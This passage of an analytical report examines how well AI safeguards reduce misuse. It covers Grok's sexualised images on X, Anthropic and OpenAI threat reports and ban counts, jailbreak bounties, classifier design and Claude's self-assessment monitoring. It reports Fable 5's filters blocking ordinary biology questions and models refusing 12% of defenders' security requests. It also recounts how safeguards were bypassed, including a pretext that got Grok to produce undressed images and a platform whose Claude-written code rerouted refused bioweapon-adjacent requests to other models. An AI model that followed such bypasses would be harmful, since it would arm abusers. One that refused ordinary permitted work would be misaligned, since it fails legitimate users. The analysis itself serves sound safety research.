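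Together, the falls in the number of images and in the sexual share would reduce sexual images by more than either would alone. Suppose Grok had been posting 100 images, 53 of them sexual. If the paywall cut the total to 22 and the filter cut the sexual share to 10%, about two sexual images would remain, a fall of 96%. But nobody appears to have published both the total and the share for the same days after the paywall. The AI Forensics brief also doesn't give the size of its January sample, and its earlier sample mostly predates the peak.

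No reliable count isolates the effect of the 14 January announcement. Such a count would have required random samples from every day between mid-December and at least the end of January, the total number of images each day, and a single classifier with enough of its results checked by hand. Researchers would also have had to save the images quickly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. A sample collected late would miss most such images and make the earlier problem look smaller than it was.

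Counting requests would also have been useful. Users made them in public replies, which stayed visible even when Grok did not respond. If requests had continued while the number of images fell, the filter would be the obvious cause. If both had fallen together, some users must have stopped asking because they had lost interest, become afraid or learned that it was pointless.

### What still worked

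Journalists tested the restrictions by trying to get around them. A day after X's announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The website and app were much more permissive. For WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, reporters used free accounts on Grok's website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothes from photographs of two men. Bouchaud told the magazine that the website would also produce photorealistic nudity that Grok on X refused. Reuters reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph had not consented. In one exchange, available on LexisNexis, a reporter said that a shy colleague would hate to see himself in a bikini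 and that the picture was for an office joke. Grok made the picture, then more extreme ones.

These tests establish that a determined user could still get such pictures, but not how many people did.

### Moves to other tools

AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reasonably presents this as evidence that people were still using Grok for explicit images after the restrictions, but it doesn't show that they had moved from X to Grok's website or app. The website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, and this report has no comparable figure from before January. Only xAI could say whether use of the website and app rose when X tightened its rules, or whether the same accounts appeared in both places.

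Outsiders had a better chance of detecting a move to other deepfake sites. Oh found that the five leading sites together averaged 79 new undressed images an hour, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. Grok's output on X fell by about 6,200 an hour. If just 2% of those images had moved to the five sites, the sites' output would have more than doubled. A count in mid-January could have detected even a slight shift to these sites, but nobody seems to have published one. Such a count would still have missed "nudify" services, where users privately create undressed images from photographs.

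Such services were easy to find. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes posts on X that advertised them independently of Grok, and says that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching the problem.

How well these tools could substitute for Grok on X depended on what the user wanted. Grok's website was better than its X account for making explicit pictures for private use, but less convenient for humiliating a woman publicly. One man with over 180,000 followers had Grok remove the hijabs of three women in a photograph and dress them in revealing clothes, and WIRED reports that the result had more than 700,000 views. He could have made the picture elsewhere and uploaded it, but on X, Grok edited the picture and posted it publicly in a single reply.

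### Other explanations for the fall

Fading novelty does not explain the first drop well. Oh's hourly count rose from about 6,700 on 5 and 6 January to over 7,700 on the 7th, so interest was still growing shortly before the paywall. By the 13th some users may have grown bored, which could account for part of the lower share of sexual images.

Threats of punishment don't fit the timing well either. On 3 January Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, yet the volume was very high four days later. Users may not have believed him, since he had been joking about the bikini pictures. The paywall could have made the threat more credible, because subscribers give payment details. DW reports that xAI limited image creation to subscribers to prevent abuse by anonymous users. The paywall may have deterred some people and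 blocked others. These two effects are hard to separate, as they are with the warnings on searches for child abuse material.

News reports may have reduced misuse by shaming some users, but they also made many others aware of the feature. Public attention and the regulators' investigations probably had most of their effect by pressing X to act, so they are causes of the restrictions more than alternative explanations for any change in misuse.

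The restrictions are the most likely cause of most of the fall on X, but how much they caused is uncertain without a comparison group like those in the Reddit studies. X's country-by-country block might have provided one, because it applied only where such pictures are illegal, but researchers would have needed to know which country each request came from.

### A public harm that took no skill

This case is closer to content moderation than most AI misuse is. Part of the harm came from people seeing the pictures, as with a hateful post, so whenever Grok didn't post a picture, someone was spared that exposure. Grok also made the pictures, so X could prevent them with a filter on the model as well as remove them afterwards.

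The users needed almost no skill. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis of 1,625 abusive requests from early January, found that more than half repeated stock wording. A simple obstacle should stop people who copy a phrase from someone else's post, and a paywall with several obvious gaps apparently stopped many of them. This supports the idea that safeguards work best against casual users, but it is weaker evidence about novices determined to do something difficult, such as make a weapon.

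Rules for a single platform left the other tools available. AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's website or app. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Because the ban targets the tools themselves, it could also reduce displacement. Researchers could test this by comparing visits to nudify sites from EU countries and from elsewhere, before and after the ban, although some visitors will hide their location.

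## Threat reports and account bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders could count the pictures that Grok posted on X, but developers have by far the best data on most other misuse. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI publish some of this data. Their threat reports describe operations they have stopped, and they also publish counts of the accounts or groups they have banned.

### What the threat reports contain

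Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. The operators ranged from suspected Russian spies to a Chinese studio whose dating apps passed off more than 4,700 AI characters as people.

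For most cases, Anthropic describes who was probably responsible, what they used Claude for and what Claude refused to do. It often adds web domains and other traces that help companies recognise the same group. In the biology cases, it leaves out institutions and countries because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm.

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.

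Of the nine influence campaigns Anthropic reported, it found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It learned of the other two through tips, one from OpenAI and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

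Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The fact that three of its six weapons cases come from China, for example, doesn't mean that half of all such misuse does. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic credits the two models' stronger safeguards for the lack of hacking cases. That may be right, but the general public can't use Mythos, Fable became available late in the period, and the reports can only include detected misuse.

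### Judging what an operation gained

Both companies rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads. The scale runs from Category One, for material that stays on one platform and within its original community, to Category Six. OpenAI put its June case in Category One because most of the posts it found had drawn little or no response. Anthropic rated eight of its nine campaigns: one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. The Category Four campaign supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic, so it had an audience before it used Claude.

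The scale measures an operation's reach, not what the model added or what the ban prevented. Anthropic says it stopped a network of about 70 fake news sites before they could build a real audience. But the network had already published at least 8,913 articles, most with little visible response, so it might well have failed anyway. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thinks the posting accounts' popularity mattered more than the text.

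Scams are harder to judge because victims pay in private. In one romance scam, the operators' messages to ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Sometimes a company can judge how much its model helped a user. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted the work to its weakest models, and after reading the exchanges, the company concluded that the help was mainly clerical. Such a review is better evidence than a lack of visible results, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

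Opinions about how much AI helps hackers have shifted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. A year later Anthropic described a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Anthropic says this would once have needed a skilled team. The case suggests that AI can replace a team, but it is weaker evidence about what AI lets novices do, because the activist may already have been a capable programmer.

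### One case from detection to ban

In May 2026 a filter on Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a military institute was to carry out the research. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated even though the filter had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

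The request had come through a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Its developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, and had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform using new subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other companies. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya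 research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

The share of requests blocked (*b* in the formula for the reduction in misuse) was high here. But the share of blocked users who get equal help elsewhere (*d*) could have been close to one, depending on how good the other model's answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report. The customers were trained scientists, but they needed no skill to switch models, because the platform did it for them. A similar service could do the same for novices.

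### What other banned users did

Several other users also came back after being banned. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic expects him to open more. The person in OpenAI's tip about Kenya had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, and Anthropic then found the operation on Claude. OpenAI also caught a probably Russian operation that had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators.

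Some users switched models because of safeguards. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

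A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system was running on the customer's own computers with a local AI model.

None of these cases gives an estimate of *d*. A company can only learn that a banned user has returned if it recognises them. The threat reports also disproportionately cover persistent, well-funded groups, which are the most likely to return. Novices who tried once and stopped would rarely appear in them.

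Developers could better estimate how many banned users move to other AI services by combining their records. They could take a random sample of banned users and count how many appeared at another participating company within three months. Companies would need a lawful way to match people without exposing their identities. The count would miss users who moved to open-weight models, but it would set a lower limit on displacement.

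### Why a count of bans cannot show a reduction

Anthropic's half-yearly updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 give these totals:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
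| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Misuse may have increased, but the number also depends on detection and on how many accounts each person opens. Leaving aside mistakes,

bans = people who break the rules × share detected × accounts per person

The number of bans can rise while misuse falls. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a model with one account each, and the developer detects 20% of them and bans 2,000 accounts. If misuse then falls to 8,000 people and detection improves to 50%, the developer bans 4,000.

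The number of reports Anthropic makes about child sexual abuse material depends partly on its detection tools. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American organisation that collects them, including 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material not yet in any database. Without that classifier, the total would have been 13% lower for the same uploads.

One person or organization can use a very large number of accounts. Anthropic traced 5,380 fraudulent accounts to a network used by one Chinese AI company, Moonshot. A ban that fails to keep someone out can also raise the total number of bans, because that person may return under a new account and be banned again.

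The grounds for bans may also have widened. Both 2025 updates mention only breaches of Anthropic's Usage Policy. The 2026 updates add its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the total can include people banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. The new wording may just describe what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason. In a separate study, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year. Either such bans are a tiny share of the total or the study covered only some of them.

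A higher ban count can also include more mistaken bans. Successful appeals show that at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If the 11% success rate applied to every ban, about 1.2 million would have been wrong, but people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. The count also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to detect, so a future fall could mean that people had become better at avoiding detection.

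### Measuring prevalence

Social media companies faced the same objection to their counts of deleted posts. A higher count could mean they were catching more of the harmful posts or that users were writing more of them. Facebook and YouTube began to publish estimates of prevalence, the share of activity that is harmful. Facebook takes a random sample of content views, and reviewers check whether the content breaks the rules. In late 2020 it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

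Unlike a count of deletions, this estimate includes harmful posts that the company missed. If the company gets better at finding and removing such posts, prevalence falls. The estimate also gives more weight to posts that more people see, which makes sense when the harm comes from seeing them.

Usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so a developer would sample conversations instead of views. Reviewers would decide whether the user asked for harmful help and whether the model gave it. For example, the developer of a service that handles 100 million conversations a day might sample 100,000 from the weeks before a new filter is introduced and 100,000 from the weeks after.

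| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the sample | 300 (0.30%) | 290 (0.29%) |
| Harmful answers in the sample | 60 (0.06%) | 30 (0.03%) |
| Estimated harmful answers a day | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 95% range | 45,000 to 75,000 | 19,000 to 41,000 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large. Harmful requests hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that the model answered fewer of them, about 10% instead of 20%. Prevalence covers only one service, so it can't replace an estimate of how much misuse moved to other services.

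At two minutes each, reading 100,000 conversations would take more than 3,000 hours. A classifier could reduce the work. If it flagged 1,000 conversations, reviewers could read all of those and a random sample of 10,000 from the other 99,000, then multiply the number of harmful conversations in the sample by 9.9 to estimate how many the classifier missed. They couldn't safely skip the sample, because a classifier can miss most of the harmful content. In the ToxicChat test, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 88% of toxic messages.

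### Rare and severe harm

Random samples are of little use for the rarest misuse. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10 million is part of a plan for a biological weapon. There would be about ten such conversations a day, but a sample of 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing even one. If reviewers found none, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 3 in 100,000, which is 3,000 conversations a day.

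Reviewers might also fail to recognise such a conversation. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions to conceal its purpose. Sampling whole accounts would help, because a reviewer could read a month of someone's activity together, but a person can also divide work between accounts.

To look for severe harm, a developer could thoroughly search the activity of a smaller group of users. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating this search could reveal a trend, unlike a selection of notable cases, because the group and period were fixed in advance. It would still cover only users whom Anthropic could link to those institutions.

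Outside tips could provide a rough check on how well a developer detects misuse. If a developer had already found 20 of 50 operations that outsiders reported to it, its detection rate would be about 40% for the kinds of operation that outsiders notice. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes such a figure in its threat reports.

### Conversations that the developer does not keep

Both sampling and investigation require someone to read private conversations. Some business customers have had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer checks each request and answer automatically and then discards them, so nobody can read them later. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with this arrangement to hide its content.

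Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why single checks aren't enough. Sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and someone using a company's stolen credentials may be detectable only from a change in the company's usual pattern of use. So in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models. Many customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking, found this hard to reconcile with their contracts and rules on confidential data.

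Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a partial solution, for public testing on 23 November 2026. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack.

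If the software flags conversations, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists them and the type of harm but contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't read the conversations.

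This should work best when the customer is a victim, for example when someone has stolen its credentials or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions. It is less suitable when the customer is responsible for the misuse or sells access to those who are, because the customer investigates the alert. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) also notes that the first version doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents.

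The system does not measure prevalence either. It looks for suspicious patterns, so alerts, like bans, will become more numerous if detection improves. Anthropic could adapt it to select conversations at random, have the customer's staff label them and collect only the totals. But customers might apply different standards and would have little reason to report their own employees' misuse, so an independent auditor would need to check some of the labels.

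OpenAI may end up with even less to examine. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company while its models process them. To estimate how common misuse is among customers who use this method, OpenAI would need their help or automated checks that run inside the protected system.

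## Anthropic's classifiers against harmful requests

An account ban comes after the user has received answers from the model. Anthropic also tries to stop harmful answers while Claude is writing them, using classifiers that check requests and replies. The company has published test results for these classifiers since January 2025, so outsiders can see how its figures have changed and what each one measures.

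### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers, which Anthropic designed to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

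Anthropic gives these rules to a language model that it has not trained to refuse, and the model writes harmful and harmless requests along with answers to them. Software translates and rewords these examples to add variety, and a model writes jailbreak attempts to go with them. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this material and on harmless text that contractors supplied. The generated examples look like chatbot conversations, unlike the social media posts used to train older moderation tools. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate more examples.

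The finished system has one classifier for requests and another for replies. As Claude writes, the reply classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of one) how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

### The automated test and the bounty

The best-known result comes from an automated test in which Anthropic ran a Claude model, with and without the classifiers, against jailbreaks it had kept out of the training material. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, meaning they were not refused, from 86% to under 5%, or 4.4% according to Anthropic's announcement. They also raised refusals on the company's chat site by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

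Anthropic chose these attacks itself, and a fixed set of attacks doesn't include the changes an attacker might make after one fails. The result is also based on refusals, so it doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers were.

A bounty programme covered both of these gaps. Anthropic invited 405 people, some of them experienced red teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field. Sharma and colleagues chose to target universal jailbreaks with novices in mind. An occasional leaked answer is of limited use to someone without training, who needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a program graded each answer by how much of the expected detail it contained.

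They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered with a level of detail similar to that model's. One report at first looked like a success, but the classifier had flagged the reply, and the software around it had then sent up to 128 more tokens.

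The bounty and the automated test covered different systems. The bounty participants attacked a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The small rise of 0.38 points comes from automated tests that Sharma and colleagues report for a later version. The summary of their paper mentions the 3,000 hours of attacks and the 0.38 points a few lines apart, so a quick reader could easily conclude that both figures describe the same classifier.

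By May 2025 Anthropic was using real-time classifiers in its products to counter these weapons risks, as its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes.

### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further attacks on the first version found 13 serious weaknesses. It counts a weakness as serious if one method got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions at least half as well as an unguarded model would.

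The new version evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it, and it works in two stages. A small classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which determines whether to block. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the larger one. The final design adds probes, which look for signs of harm in the calculations Claude has already done while writing the reply, so they need almost no extra compute.

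Anthropic ran the final design on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads the whole exchange. That classifier used about 50% more computing power than the first generation, so the final design needs roughly 27 times less than the first generation did.

Human testers attacked the intermediate versions too:

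| System | Queries from testers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version, before probes | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The rate halved, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems in the table were equally weak, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The comparison with the two-stage version is firmer, although its testers had different questions and were rewarded differently.

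Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner is therefore evidence about how well a system resists the kind of people who enter bounties, and it is better evidence about novices than about a well-funded group. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design either, in 1,700 hours of attempts, but people had spent well over twice as long on the 2025 prototype.

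Attackers who get past the filters may also get worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to ordinary graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But the researchers warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

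Anthropic now relies less on people to find weaknesses in its classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the attacker to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined could, and in October it declared the goal met. Withstanding a stronger attacker is better evidence that a classifier works, but outsiders can't easily check an attacker that only Anthropic can run.

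A higher percentage can also come from an easier test. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after US export controls, Anthropic said a new classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one method the company had already studied, while the 95% from 2025 covers many attacks that the classifier had not trained on.

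### Claude as its own monitor

In October 2026 Anthropic described a different approach, which it had been using since June. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) explains that after each reply the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

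This takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, puts the extra computing at under 2%, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system.

Business Today describes self-assessment as passive monitoring, invisible to users, that flags conversations for later review. It doesn't block anything. It can lead to a ban, but only after the user has received the answer.

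O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model's report about itself. If a jailbreak has led Claude to treat a request as acceptable, its self-assessment a moment later may repeat the error, whereas a separate classifier took no part in the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, since separate classifiers are worse at understanding context. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm, especially when users try to evade it.

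Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that nothing else had identified. Prothom Alo reports that in August self-assessment picked up more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. In another test, the researchers removed all examples of certain kinds of fraud and cyberattack from the training material, and Claude still recognised about 90% of them. None of this gives a detection rate for real misuse, because nobody knows how much self-assessment missed.

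### 78% of what?

For Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model working from written instructions.

The 78% measures self-assessment's agreement with a stronger classifier, not its recall, which is the share of all harmful conversations it flags. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. It might also flag anywhere from none to all of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall is between 62% and 82%. If the stronger classifier finds only 500, the range widens to between 39% and 89%.

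The lower end is more likely if both systems tend to misjudge the same conversations, which is plausible for two language models judging the same text. But some misuse was found only by self-assessment, which suggests that the two systems miss somewhat different things. Mistakes by the stronger classifier would also change the figure, because self-assessment is marked wrong whenever it correctly passes a harmless conversation that the stronger classifier flagged.

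To measure recall against known harm, Anthropic could have its staff label a random sample of conversations, as it would to estimate prevalence, or mix real conversations with test ones in which red teamers had obtained harmful help. The test conversations would take less work, but they would only measure recall for the kinds of misuse the red teamers thought of.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the 78% detection rate and the 1% false-positive rate hold for a million conversations, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 7% of the 10,770 flags would be correct.

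Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier here. Harmless conversations are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the real misuse. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful conversations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which is the number that developers know least about.

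| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Snowflake, a data software company, reports in *Beyond the Prompt* that its staff reviewed 610 sessions its own detector had flagged in employees' work with AI agents. They confirmed 21 (about 3%) as real problems and found that 561 were authorised work. Most of the authorised sessions involved ordinary tasks that looked risky, such as checking permissions or reviewing security.

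A false flag does little damage if it only puts a conversation in a queue for review. At two minutes each, reading all 10,770 conversations would take about 360 hours, but reviewers can start with those Claude marked as most urgent. Anthropic could also have the stronger classifier check the flagged conversations before reviewers read them, running it on about 1% of the traffic.

A filter that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt nearly 10,000 harmless ones in every million. The second-generation classifiers flagged only about 500 exchanges per million, including both correct and mistaken flags, but they covered a much narrower set of harms.

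### Traffic that the filters never saw

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people took part, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

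Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff read 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high risk, excluding authorised attack tests, and found none in which the model had given an attacker usable help. That is reassuring, but the scan was itself a classifier and could have missed harmful conversations. The contractors, as paid workers, were also probably less likely than anonymous users to attempt this kind of misuse.

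The gap matters for the published figures because *b*, the share of people whom a safeguard blocks, depends on whether the safeguard is running. If a classifier stops 95% of the attempts it sees but covers only 90% of the traffic, it stops 85.5% of all attempts. Attack tests measure the 95%. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 didn't consider the contractor system.

### Wrongly blocked users

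The burden on ordinary users rose again after falling from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards interfered with about 5% of normal requests, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The increase came from broader blocking rather than a hundredfold loss of accuracy. Because Fable 5 was much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic extended the classifiers to most of biology and much of cybersecurity. It also deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

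When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older, less capable Claude model instead of refusing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered this in the first days. The blocks also affected independent tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when testers ignored the blocks and 56% when they counted blocked answers as failures. The difference between these scores overstates the loss to users, who would normally get the older model's answer.

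Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate people. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these blocks by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally reacts to dangerous requests, but it doesn't report how often the old and new versions did so. Readers therefore can't tell whether the change that helped students and patients also weakened protection against misuse. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology.

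In defence of the strict filters, thezvi argues that without them, users would have had the older model all of the time instead of 5% of the time. Anthropic likewise says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a fair defence of Fable 5's filters, but it depends on accepting Anthropic's view that the model was too dangerous to release without them.

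The best measurement of how much safeguards lower performance on harmless tasks comes from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September. They are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, to cyber safeguards reacting to tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also says that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the model ran on the weaker substitute model.

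Security researchers have particular reason to complain about the classifiers, because defending a system often requires the same steps as attacking it. In its account of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, and work for bug bounties. This work differs from crime because it has permission from the system's owner, which a classifier can't verify from the text. Nick Biasini of the security team Cisco Talos told IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that a defender in the middle of an incident can't have a model refusing requests.

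*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured how often AI models refused requests from students defending live systems in a US competition, though not for Anthropic in particular. The models refused 12% of the 2,390 requests outright, including 44% of those about strengthening a system against attack and 34% of those about analysing malicious software. They were 2.7 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words that attackers also use, even when the student had explained the situation. The old toxicity classifiers were also misled by vocabulary. Because everyone in the data was a defender, the study can't show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped.

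### Harm that only one model can supply

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 include an exception to account for displacement. The company tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It is less strict about flaws those models can find, since blocking that help would hinder defenders and send attackers to another tool. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic went further and allowed all users to look for flaws in source code, while keeping what it calls a wider safety margin elsewhere.

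Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same reasoning. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already checks for it.

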